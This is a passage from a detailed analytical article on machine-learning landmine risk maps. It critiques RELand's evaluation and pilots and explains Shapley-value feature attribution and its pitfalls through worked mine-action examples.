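| Neural network, all features | 198 (243) | 28 (24) |
| TabNet | 133 (148) | 26 (25) |
| RELand | 132 (134) | 29 (22) |
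| Neural network with IRM, no mask | 107 (105) | 32 (24) |

RELand's 132 is 42% below the 227 for logistic regression on distance alone, which Dulce Rubio uses to represent current practice. His conclusion that RELand halves false alarms and clearance time goes too far. The figure is an average over contaminated cells, and a team working down the list would pass many more clear cells before reaching the last contaminated one. Survey teams also interview people, so distance to the nearest event is a weak substitute for what they do.

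The standard deviations are about as large as the averages. RELand ranked 493 clear cells above a contaminated one in Chigorodó, where only 0.03% of cells were contaminated, and none in La Unión. Much of this spread arises because some municipalities are harder for any model, so it doesn't prove that RELand's advantage is due to chance. Testing that would require comparing the models within each municipality, but the paper gives municipality-level results only for RELand.

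There is also reason to think the results overstate RELand's performance. RELand trains for 500 rounds, and Dulce Rubio and colleagues kept the version that did best on the validation data. The description suggests that these data came from the same held-out municipality that supplied the final result. If so, they chose the version partly by using the test area's known answers, which would not be available for unsurveyed land.

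The mask reduced accuracy somewhat. The network with IRM but no mask, which is a black box (a model whose workings people can't follow), ranked on average 107 clear cells above a contaminated one, 25 fewer than RELand. That loss is modest, and much smaller than the gain from IRM, which took the black-box network from 198 to 107. But the two models' scores have a correlation of only 0.75, so some cells would get quite different scores depending on which model an organisation chose.

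The results from Bolívar, a department far from the training area, are more mixed. RELand ranked an average of 247 clear cells above a contaminated one, fewer than the 322 for the neural network that used only distance to the nearest event. But the one-feature network had the better precision-recall score, 13.1 against 10.4. This score depends heavily on the top of the list, which is the only part that a manager with two survey teams will use. Both scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 19.5 and 12.4. RELand's average score comes almost entirely from two of the five municipalities. In the other three, where about one cell in 2,500 was contaminated, its score was close to zero.

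Giving RELand some local data did not solve this. When Dulce Rubio and colleagues trained it further on the other Bolívar municipalities, the average number of clear cells ranked above a contaminated one improved, falling to 174, but the precision-recall score worsened, falling to under 3. A national authority that wants to use a model in a new province should therefore ask how it compares with the simple distance rule when each selects roughly as many sites as the authority's teams can visit.

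### Usable models with different reasons

Dulce Rubio and colleagues also trained a version of RELand without IRM. It predicted somewhat worse than the final model but better than most of the alternatives, so an organisation could reasonably have used it. The table below shows some of the feature importances for that version, the final model, and a version with IRM but only one decision block. Each column adds up to 100 across all features, including those not shown.

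| Feature | ERM, two blocks | IRM, two blocks (final RELand) | IRM, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events within 500 metres | 5.49 | 11.28 | 12.33 |
| Events within 2 kilometres | 6.91 | 0.81 | 11.53 |
| Rainfall | 4.39 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Livestock land | 0.74 | 3.87 | 0.02 |
| Distance to coca crops | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Rainfall matters in the ERM version but has minimal importance in the final model, while the opposite is true of livestock land. Dulce Rubio and colleagues prefer the final model's list because they consider rainfall an indirect influence that could mislead people, and because animals would set off or reveal mines on grazing land. However, whether grazing makes land safer is a causal question, which can't be settled using importance scores.

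Their preference is reasonable, but it doesn't make the ERM version's explanation false. Each list may faithfully describe its own model. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same crime. It often happens when features overlap, because a model can get similar information from rainfall, altitude or vegetation.

The number of blocks, a technical setting that deminers have no reason to care about, also changes the list. The two IRM versions differ in this setting, and the importance of livestock land goes from 0.02 in one to 3.87 in the other. The published table has only one value per feature for each version, with no measure of spread. The order might change again if someone retrained the same model from a different random starting point.

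IRM also had a mixed effect on the importance of past events. The total importance of the seven features that describe events around a cell fell from 26 in the ERM version to 21 in the final model, but the importance of events within 500 metres doubled.

Armed groups in Colombia used mines to protect coca, so a local expert would probably rank distance to coca crops near the top, but it is at or near the bottom in all three versions. The most likely reason is that other features carry the same information. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the table that coca has nothing to do with mines.

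When two good models give different reasons for their scores, a mine action centre would do better to compare their maps than to just pick the more plausible list of reasons. A plausible list can belong to the worse map. Where both models give a cell a high score, the disagreement about reasons matters less for the decision to visit. Where the scores differ, the choice of model determines who gets a survey team, so local knowledge should count for more.

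RELand gives one set of feature importances for the whole model, so a village can't use them to learn why its own land scored low. The importances also don't show direction, so a reader who sees 3.87 for livestock land must guess whether grazing raises or lowers the score. Dulce Rubio and colleagues checked the explanation by looking at prediction maps and talking to domain experts. Experts can catch an absurd result, but they may also approve a list of importances because it matches what they already believe. The paper reports no experiment on whether the importances helped anyone understand the model or make a better decision.

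### The pilots in Colombia and Afghanistan

The Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines tested RELand in two municipalities that nobody had surveyed. Colombian law requires people from the affected communities to do the demining, so Dulce Rubio travelled there in May 2023 to train them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Each Year, Landmines Kill Residents of War-Torn Countries*. The campaign started using the system that August, and by the end of the year its teams had found three mines in the region where RELand predicted many and none in the region where it predicted few. They had found no more in either region by May 2024.

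This is encouraging but very weak evidence. If both regions had been equally contaminated and the teams had searched them equally hard, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of finding all three mines in the high-risk region. Mines also tend to occur in groups, so the three may amount to a single discovery. A proper evaluation would report how much land the teams searched in each region, for how long, and what they would have searched without the map.

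Residents of one municipality had asked for two areas to get priority, and RELand also scored those areas as hazardous. Dulce Rubio and colleagues treat this agreement as validation, and it does suggest that the map is sensible. But a team that had asked the residents would have gone to the same two areas without the map.

Full results have been slow to appear. The original paper gave six months as the expected wait for initial findings, and in November 2024 Dulce Rubio expected full results within another six months. In 2025 UNOPS, the UN agency that runs many mine action projects, announced in *AI innovation transforms mine action* that RELand had reduced false alarms and sped up land release in Colombia, but it gave no figures. Dulce Rubio's CV from September 2025 lists no publication of the field results. He also co-wrote *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and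 colleagues, May 2026), a paper on the Colombian data that reports simulations and no new findings from the pilot.

Collins, Fragniere and Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Advancements in Mine Action*, describe a model for Afghanistan that scores hazardous areas already in the database to predict whether survey teams will confirm or cancel them. It averages the scores of a purpose-built neural network and two models that each combine many decision trees. In the validation data, 99.07% of the top-scoring tenth of areas were contaminated.

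How impressive that number is depends on how many of the recorded areas were contaminated to begin with, which Collins and colleagues don't report. If 90% were, choosing areas at random would already give 90%. The share of low-scoring areas that turned out to have mines would matter more for deciding what to cancel. Dulce Rubio reports that the system identified 81 areas for priority work, but not what deminers then found there.

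The Afghan team also changed the method of explanation, because a mask inside one network can't explain an average of three models. They used SHAP, a separate method based on Shapley values, to list the most relevant features for each area. Unlike RELand's mask, this list gives survey staff reasons specific to a particular place. But the developers gave up having an explanation built into the model when they adapted the system for another country.

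### The case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work on ranking supplied one of the measures used to test RELand, would probably object to this. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues against training a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. If it matches in only nine cases out of ten, users don't know which explanations are wrong.

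Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones for tabular data with meaningful features, once developers have prepared the data carefully. In her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. She explains this with the Rashomon effect, which occurs when many different models fit the data about equally well. When that happens, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

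She also argues that people often have information that isn't in the database, and that they can't combine it with a score unless they know what the score already includes. Otherwise, they might count one accident twice.

RELand only partly meets Rudin's standard. People can see its masks, but the layers behind them are still a neural network that nobody could follow by hand. Two simpler designs would come closer to meeting the standard.

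A scorecard adds up small whole numbers, so a team could use it on paper. It might give a cell three points for an event within 500 metres and one point for coca within a kilometre, then list how many training cells with each total were contaminated.

An additive model is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values, usually on the log-odds scale:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

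In an invented example, a cell is in a region where the starting value *b* is −4.12, equivalent to a score of 0.016. An event 300 metres away adds 2.0, nearby coca adds 0.6, and a school subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.92, or a score of about 0.13. If the team leader finds out that the event was in another valley and there is no other event close by, they can take away the 2.0 and get a score of about 0.02. The model calculates its score from these same numbers, so they explain it faithfully, and their signs show whether each feature raises or lowers the score.

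Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively, but using it to send those patients home would have been dangerous. In an additive model, doctors could see the problem and remove it. A mine action centre could check in the same way whether a model gives remote land low risk scores just because few people were there to report accidents.

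### Objections to Rudin, and recent comparisons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should count for more than explanation in medicine. Doctors have long used drugs without understanding why they work, and careful testing justifies this. On this view, a well-tested black box may deserve more trust than a transparent model that performs worse. The argument is strong where outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. It is weaker in mine action, where a pilot can run for most of a year and find three mines, and where nobody learns whether low-scoring land is mined until a team gets there.

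Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, has questioned whether simple types of model are easier to understand. A weighted sum of hundreds of obscure features may be harder to follow than a small neural network. An additive model with 70 curves would also be hard to follow, so developers would have to cut it to perhaps ten features and test how much accuracy it loses. Additive models also miss combinations, such as high ground that matters only near an old camp, unless developers add a term for them. Rudin herself accepts that good interpretable models can take more work to build.

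Recent evidence from outside mine action mostly supports her on accuracy. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 standard datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This may not hold for landmines, where contaminated cells are rare and a model has to work in districts that were not in its training data.

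Cortes-Gomez and colleagues made the closest comparison for landmines. They used RELand's public data to simulate sending clearance teams to 10% of the cells in Granada, a municipality in Antioquia where about 10% of cells were contaminated. When they chose the cells with logistic regression, a simple additive model based on a weighted sum, 35% of the chosen cells were contaminated. When they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, 39% were contaminated.

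When the simulated programme checked another 10% of the cells on the ground before sending clearance teams, XGBoost's figure rose from 39% to 70%. The best cells to check were those near the cut-off, where the scores leave the most doubt about whether to send a team. Checking randomly chosen cells, with logistic regression, raised the figure only from 35% to 39%. Well-chosen field checks made far more difference than the choice between these two models. However, the simulation assumes that a check is always accurate, which isn't true of real surveys. It also sends clearance teams to the highest-scoring cells with no check, which would be hard to reconcile with land release standards.

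Simple models do less well in RELand's own results. Logistic regression with all the features ranked 258 clear cells above a contaminated one, almost twice as many as RELand, although its precision-recall score was only four points lower. Logistic regression can only fit straight lines, so an additive model with curves might close some of the gap. Dulce Rubio and colleagues tested neither such a model nor a scorecard. Their data and code are public, so another group could train both on the same 15 municipalities and find out how many extra clear cells a survey team would have to visit if it used a model it could check by hand.

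## How is one cell's risk score divided among its features?

An additive model shows how much each feature contributes to a score, but a neural network or a large set of decision trees does not. In these models, a recorded event may raise the score a lot in one cell and hardly at all in another, depending on the other features. Developers therefore need a rule for dividing a cell's score among its features. They usually use the Shapley value, as the Afghan model's developers did.

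The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people earn by cooperating. How much one person adds depends on who has already joined, so each person's share is the average amount they add across every possible order in which people could join one at a time. In a risk map, features take the place of people, and the amount to divide is the difference between the cell's score and the average score.

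### A cell with three features

In this invented example, a model uses three features: a recorded event within 500 metres (H), coca nearby (C) and livestock grazing (G). One cell has all three and a score of 10.6%, compared with an average of 1.6% over the region.

The calculation starts with the score expected when only some of the cell's features are known. Software keeps the known values, fills in the rest with values from other cells, runs the model on each of these made-up cells and averages the scores.

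| Known features | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| H | 9.6 |
| C | 3.6 |
| G | 0.6 |
| H and C | 17.6 |
| H and G | 5.6 |
| C and G | 1.6 |
| H, C and G | 10.6 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. The next table shows how many percentage points each feature adds when its turn comes.

| Order | H | C | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, C, G | 8 | 8 | −7 | 9 |
| H, G, C | 8 | 5 | −4 | 9 |
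| C, H, G | 14 | 2 | −7 | 9 |
| C, G, H | 9 | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| G, H, C | 5 | 5 | −1 | 9 |
| G, C, H | 9 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Average | 8.83 | 3.83 | −3.67 | 9.0 |

In the third row, for example, coca comes first and takes the expected score from 1.6 to 3.6. The event then takes it from 3.6 to 17.6, which is 14 points. Averaging the six steps for H gives its contribution:

(8 + 8 + 14 + 9 + 5 + 9) / 6 = 53 / 6 ≈ 8.83

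The general formula groups together the orders that give the same step. For feature *i* out of *d* features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected score when those features are known. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before *i*. With three features it is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both of the others, and 1/6 when S holds one of them. For H this gives:

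(1/3 × 8) + (1/6 × 14) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/3 × 9) ≈ 8.83

Coca's contribution of +3.83 is an average of amounts that vary widely, and it doesn't match any of them. Coca adds only 1 point when grazing is the only other known fact, but 8 points when the only other known fact is the event.

### Why use this rule?

Every row of the second table starts at 1.6 and ends at 10.6, so its steps add up to 9.0, and so do the averages of those steps across rows. This is why Shapley contributions always sum to the score minus the average score, a property called efficiency.

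The rule has three more properties, or axioms. Two features that add the same amount in every situation get equal contributions (symmetry). A feature that never changes the expected score gets zero (dummy). If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two models (additivity). Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

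Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing explanation methods together under this rule and named the result SHAP. Their proof uses a property called consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's contribution can't go down. This is useful to a mine action centre that replaces one version of a model with another. The uniqueness result holds when symmetry is also assumed. Lundberg and Lee stated that their proof could do without symmetry, but Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a University of Amsterdam thesis.

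The axioms determine how to divide the gap once the table of expected scores exists, but not how to fill in the unknown features or which cells to take the values from. Two analysts can therefore both follow Shapley's rule exactly and still get different contributions for the same cell.

### How software makes it practical

With three features, the calculation requires eight expected scores. With RELand's 70 features, it would require 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 billion trillion. Each expected score is an average over many runs of the model, so software has to use shortcuts.

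One shortcut is to try a few thousand random orders instead of all of them. Halving the random error takes four times as many orders, and two runs on the same cell may produce slightly different results. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP is more efficient. It computes expected scores for a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to them, with one coefficient per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that with the right weights and every set included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

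Models made of decision trees allow a much better shortcut. A decision tree scores a cell by applying a series of tests, such as whether there is an event within 500 metres, and following the branch for each result. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all the feature sets would end up at each final branch. Where a feature is unknown, the original version follows both branches and weights them by how many training cells went each way. The result is exact for that way of treating unknown features. The work grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of final branches in a tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 final branches and a depth of 6, the product is about 2.3 million, which a laptop can handle.

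LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one case and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

In the example, suppose LIME counts only the original cell and the copies that hide one feature each. Hiding H takes the expected score from 10.6 to 1.6, hiding C takes it to 5.6, and hiding G takes it to 17.6. The weights are therefore H +9, C +5 and G −7, which add up to 7, not 9. Grazing looks more important than coca, whereas the Shapley values put coca slightly ahead. LIME describes what happens close to this cell, while the Shapley values also count cases where little else is known. A wider neighbourhood would change LIME's weights, and users have to choose the width by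 judgement.

Such disagreements are common. Krishna and colleagues compared six of these methods on four tasks (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features.

### Choosing the comparison group

The average of 1.6 is taken over all cells in the region. If an analyst instead compares the cell only with others that have a recorded event within 500 metres, the starting average is 9.6 and the gap to explain is only 1 point. Coca adds 8 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after grazing, so its contribution is the average, +6.5. Grazing's contribution is −5.5. The event's contribution is zero because every cell in the comparison has one nearby.

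Both answers are correct. The first explains why the cell scores higher than ordinary land in the region, and the second explains why it scores a little higher than other places with a recorded event. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the overall average may not be what anyone expected. To tell villagers why the next village came first, an analyst can use one cell from that village as the whole comparison group.

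The comparison group may also explain a puzzling result from Lebanon. In *A location-based model using GIS with machine learning*, Saliba, Tout and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on about 630,000 10-by-10-metre cells. They used Shapley values only to rank ten features across the whole model, gave no contributions for individual cells, and didn't specify which version of the method they used. Distance to forests and elevation ranked highest. Visibility from military observation posts ranked last, although the paper calls it the most important feature militarily, because soldiers tend to mine ground they can't see.

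Saliba and colleagues attribute this to visibility being a yes-or-no feature, but such a feature can have a large Shapley value, as H does in the example. A more likely reason is that they had already used visibility and the confrontation lines to choose the study area. The cells being compared were therefore fairly similar in those respects, so the two features accounted for less of the difference between their scores. Removing the military features still lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 95.9%, which means about 60% more errors. Someone who saw only the ranking might have dropped visibility from the next model.

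### Probability or log-odds

Many models compute a total in log-odds and then convert it to a probability. Software can divide either number among the features. The standard SHAP package divides the log-odds by default for an XGBoost classifier, but normally divides the probability for a random forest.

A contribution of +2.0 in log-odds raises one cell's risk from 1.6% to about 11% and another's from 27% to 73%. A team leader who sees "+2.0" on both can't tell that the second change is five times as large in percentage points.

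The scale also affects whether features seem to reinforce each other. In the example, the event adds 8 percentage points by itself and 14 when coca is already known, so the combination looks especially dangerous. But the event multiplies the odds by about 6.5 by itself and by about 5.7 after coca, so on that scale the two features hardly interact and, if anything, overlap slightly. Percentage points are easier to explain to someone in the field, while log-odds are closer to how many models compute the score. The map has to state which unit the programme uses.

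### Filling in the unknown features

When a feature is unknown, software can draw its value from the comparison group without regard to the known features (independent filling-in, which papers call "marginal" or "interventional"). It can instead draw only values that tend to occur with the known ones (conditional filling-in). The two methods give the same results if the features are unrelated, but features on a map are usually related.

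In another invented example, a model uses only recorded events, scoring a cell 9% if it has an event nearby and 1% if it doesn't. One cell in ten has an event nearby, so the average score is 1.8%. Among cells near roads, three in ten do, so the average there is 3.4%. A cell near both an event and a road scores 9%, which is 7.2 percentage points above the overall average.

With independent filling-in, knowing about the road changes nothing, so the event gets all 7.2 points. With conditional filling-in, the road adds 1.6 points if it comes first, because it makes an event more likely, and nothing if it comes second. The road therefore gets 0.8 points, even though the model doesn't use it, and the event gets 6.4.

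Some researchers want this because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for something sensitive, while others think it absurd. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice as between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

Kumar and colleagues argue that both options have serious faults. The conditional one requires knowing how all the features vary together, which takes more modelling to estimate. Its results also depend on which related features the analyst lists. Independent filling-in avoids this but creates impossible cases. For instance, RELand counts events within 500 metres and within 2 kilometres, and independent filling-in could produce a cell with one event within 500 metres and none within 2 kilometres. No such cell appears in the training data, so the model's score for it is more or less arbitrary, but that score still goes into the average. In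 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

Independent filling-in is probably the better default for checking a risk map. It gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so an analyst looking for a bad record will search among inputs the model used. Most software now uses it too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP offers both methods and that recent releases default to the independent one.

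The word "SHAP" in a report doesn't show which version someone used. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described independent filling-in as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) said that the conditional version had become standard. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that papers report such choices. A mine action centre could include a shorter checklist in its supplier contract, covering the comparison group, the scale and the filling-in method.

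### What to tell a team leader

The three contributions in the worked example could go on a survey team's task sheet like this:

"This cell scores 10.6, compared with an average of 1.6 for the region. Most of the difference comes from an event recorded within 500 metres (about 9 points). Nearby coca raises the score by about 4 points, and livestock grazing lowers it by about 4. The first thing to check is when and where the event happened."

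The text states the comparison, starts with the feature the team can investigate, and gives the numbers without false precision. It also does not present the score as a probability.

A team leader may still misread it in a few ways. One is to treat a contribution as the amount the score would change if the fact turned out to be false. Suppose the event really happened in another valley. Subtracting 8.83 from 10.6 gives about 1.8, but the correct score comes from running the model again with no event nearby. If one cell in ten has an event, and the software filled in the features independently, the expected score of 1.6 for coca and grazing is a mixture:

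0.1 × 10.6 + 0.9 × (score without the event) = 1.6

The score without the event is therefore 0.6. Subtraction worked for the additive model because each of its features always added the same amount on the log-odds scale. It doesn't generally work for Shapley values.

Another mistake is to assume that a positive contribution means raising the feature would raise the risk. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model *f*(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is zero when *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, so *x* gets a contribution of +2, but the output peaks there and raising *x* further lowers it. Similarly, a positive contribution from altitude might mean that fighters mined the middle slopes. A team that took it to mean that higher ground is more dangerous would look in the wrong place.

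Reading the contributions as causes is the most dangerous mistake. Coca gets +3.83 because cells near coca were contaminated more often in the training data. The contribution would be the same whether armed groups mined land to protect the crop or coca and mines are both common in remote places for other reasons.

Grazing is worse because a lack of it may be a result of contamination, since people keep their animals off land they believe is mined. The model can still use grazing as a clue, and −3.67 describes that use correctly, but it doesn't mean that cattle make land safer. If a family sells its herd and the next livestock map shows no grazing, the score goes up although nothing in the ground has changed. Moving cattle onto a suspected field would lower the score while putting the cattle in danger.

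Technical papers sometimes add to the confusion by saying that independent filling-in has a causal interpretation. They mean that it shows how the model's output changes when someone changes an input, which in mine action means editing the database. A method called causal SHAP also changes the features that depend on the known ones. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the method keeps Shapley's formula and replaces only the expected scores. To use it, someone has to supply a diagram of which features cause which. It still explains the model's score, so finding out why a particular field has no cattle on it means asking the owner.

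### Objections to the theory

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms, especially additivity. Additivity suits models that add features together but can give uninformative answers for others. For example, if a model multiplies two unrelated features, each with an average of zero, values of 10 and 0.1 produce an output of 1, and each feature gets 0.5. Each would also get 0.5 if both values were 1.

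An equal split is defensible here, since neither feature has any effect until the other is known. But two equal bars on a chart don't show that the features only have an effect together. Extensions of the method also assign contributions to pairs of features. In the worked example, the event alone raises the expected score by 8 points, coca alone by 2, and both together by 16, so 6 points come from the combination. Reporting the pair contributions makes the explanation more accurate, but 70 features form 2,415 pairs.

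*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a more radical objection. It shows that a feature can get a Shapley value of zero even though the prediction depends on it, while a feature that makes no difference to the prediction gets a nonzero value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features. The version below rescales its numbers into invented risk scores.

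| | No coca | Coca |
|---|---|---|
| No event | 0% | 8% |
| Event | 6% | 6% |

A cell with both an event and coca scores 6%, and coca makes no difference once there is an event. If the four combinations of event and coca are equally common, the average score is 5%. The expected score is 6% if only the event is known and 7% if only coca is known. The event therefore adds 1 point when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. Coca adds 2 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, so its average contribution is +1. A surveyor reading these contributions would go and look at the coca, although the event alone is enough to fix the score at 6%.

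Equal frequencies are unrealistic, because events and coca are fairly rare. If each occurs in one cell in ten, independently of the other, the average falls to 1.32%. The event then gets +1.44 and coca gets +3.24. The event's credit is no longer exactly zero, but coca, which makes no difference in this cell, still gets more than twice as much credit as the event, which determines the score.

Part of the problem comes from this odd model, in which an event raises the score where there is no coca and lowers it where there is, so the effects cancel. A feature that never lowers the expected score can have a contribution of zero only if it never raises the score either. Developers could therefore report the range of steps behind each contribution, such as 5 to 14 points for H in the worked example. An analyst who saw a range from negative to positive would know that the average may be misleading.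 Reporting ranges wouldn't resolve the other half of the objection, because even a model without this reversal can give coca credit it doesn't deserve in this cell.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep Shapley's rule but trace the problem to the use of expected scores, which they suggest replacing. For each set of features, they enter 1 if knowing their values is enough to guarantee the prediction, and 0 if it isn't. They then apply the usual formula. In the small example, the event gets 1 and coca gets 0.

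Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They scored the agreement between the two feature rankings from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top three features. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a small iris flower dataset, but only 0.05 to 0.53 on most of the others and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger datasets.

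Low agreement doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may have no effect on the model's output, carry no information about the outcome, add nothing to predictive accuracy, or have no causal effect. They argue that researchers should test methods against each other only when the methods are known to target the same meaning. SHAP divides a prediction's distance from the average among the features, while nuSHAP identifies facts sufficient for the prediction, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to match.

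The critics' question is often the more practical one for a risk map, because a survey manager may want to know which facts are enough to keep a cell above the cut-off, whatever its other features are. Ordinary contributions, which add up to the gap, are better for an analyst who wants to know where an unusually high score came from. Applying nuSHAP to the score instead of the cut-off also requires deciding how close two scores must be to count as the same.

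The alternative is also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that for some very simple kinds of model, deciding whether a feature is relevant in the critics' sense is intractable in general. Therefore, no measure that always gives irrelevant features zero can be fast to compute in every case. For complex models, nuSHAP avoids this problem by checking only a sample of cases, so a fact that "guarantees" a high score has been shown to do so only in the sampled cells.

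## What goes wrong when feature contributions are computed for places on a map?

In the worked example, each of the three features supplied its own information. In real map data, features often share information, neighbouring cells resemble each other, and records depend on where people looked as well as on where the mines are. Each of these can produce a misleading list of reasons even when the software works correctly.

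### When two columns hold the same fact

Suppose a clerk loads the accident database twice, so that "recorded event within 500 metres" appears in two identical columns. The example cell still scores 10.6%, because the second column adds no information. With conditional filling-in, which draws unknown values from cells that match the known ones, knowing one column is as good as knowing both. But the contributions change:

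| | Event | Copy of event | Coca | Grazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event column | +8.83 | none | +3.83 | −3.67 |
| Two identical columns | +4.33 | +4.33 | +4.67 | −4.33 |

Coca now has the largest contribution. A team leader who reads only the top line would ask about coca first, although the land, the accident and the score have not changed.

The two event columns share the credit because whichever comes first gets the whole effect and the other adds nothing. Coca gains credit because it adds 5 or 8 points once the event is known, but only 1 or 2 before that. With two event columns, at least one comes before coca in two-thirds of the orders, compared with half when there is only one.

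Many risk models include features that nearly duplicate one another. RELand, for example, has seven overlapping features that describe past events around a cell. Spreading credit among related features can be useful because it can reveal dependencies that nobody had noticed, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, but it is less useful on a task sheet.

With independent filling-in, the result depends on how the model uses the two columns. If it uses only the first, that column gets +8.83 and the copy gets zero, which describes the model faithfully. But training could just as easily have produced a model that uses the second column or a mixture of both, which is the Rashomon effect again. *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026), a paper on explaining map models, cites evidence that correlated inputs can make contributions vary widely between equally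 accurate models. Sarpong and Commey report Aas, Jullum and Løland's view that the impossible cells created by independent filling-in can give highly correlated features implausibly large contributions.

The usual remedy is to group the two columns as one player, so that the software always reveals or hides them together. In the example, this restores the original contributions of +8.83, +3.83 and −3.67. The analyst has to group the columns before the calculation. Adding up the two event contributions afterwards gives 8.67, which makes the event the largest contributor again but leaves coca at 4.67.

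Kumar and colleagues discuss another remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the copy must always come after the original, the copy gets zero. But if all the permitted orders count equally, the original column gets 8.67 and coca stays at 4.67, so grouping works better in this example.

Grouping features can also hide effects that offset each other. Suppose an analyst combines coca and grazing into "land use". Adding land use leaves the expected score at 1.6 if the event is not yet known, and raises it from 9.6 to 10.6 once the event is known. The contribution of land use is the average of these two changes, 0 and 1, which is +0.5. A team leader would conclude that land use hardly matters in this cell, when coca pushes the score up and grazing pushes it down by about as much.

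A sensible rule for mine action is to group features that come from the same record. The number of events within 500 metres, the number within 2 kilometres and the distance to the nearest one would form one group, "recorded events", which a surveyor can check by looking up the same few reports. This rule doesn't help with features like altitude and rainfall, which come from different sources but are correlated because mountains are wetter.

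### Location as a feature

Some models include each cell's longitude and latitude so they can learn that one valley is more dangerous than another for reasons the other features don't capture. Ordinary SHAP then gives separate contributions to longitude and latitude. A contribution of "longitude +3" is no use to a survey team, because a line of longitude runs from pole to pole.

Li (2023), in *GeoShapley*, treats the coordinates as a single player. The method also separates the part of each feature's effect that depends on where the cell is. The score becomes the sum of four parts:

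score = φ₀ + φ_GEO + Σⱼ φⱼ + Σⱼ φ_(GEO, j)

Here φ₀ is the average score in the comparison group and φ_GEO is the effect of the location itself. For each other feature *j*, φⱼ is its effect regardless of location, and φ_(GEO, j) is its extra effect in this place.

In an invented example, a model uses only location and a nearby recorded accident. The expected score is 2% if neither is known, 3% if only the location is known, 6% if only the accident is known, and 11% if both are. On its own, the location adds 1 point and the accident adds 4, for a score of 7%, and the remaining 4 points come from the combination. A team leader could take this to mean that an accident here raises the score about twice as much as an accident elsewhere, which might be a good reason to ask what was different about the fighting in this valley.

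Geographers already had a tool for such questions, geographically weighted regression (GWR). It fits a separate regression at each place, giving nearby observations more weight than distant ones, which produces a map of how strongly each feature matters. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, and a "multiscale" version gives each feature its own bandwidth. Li's method can produce comparable maps from other kinds of model by adding a feature's two effects and dividing the sum by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

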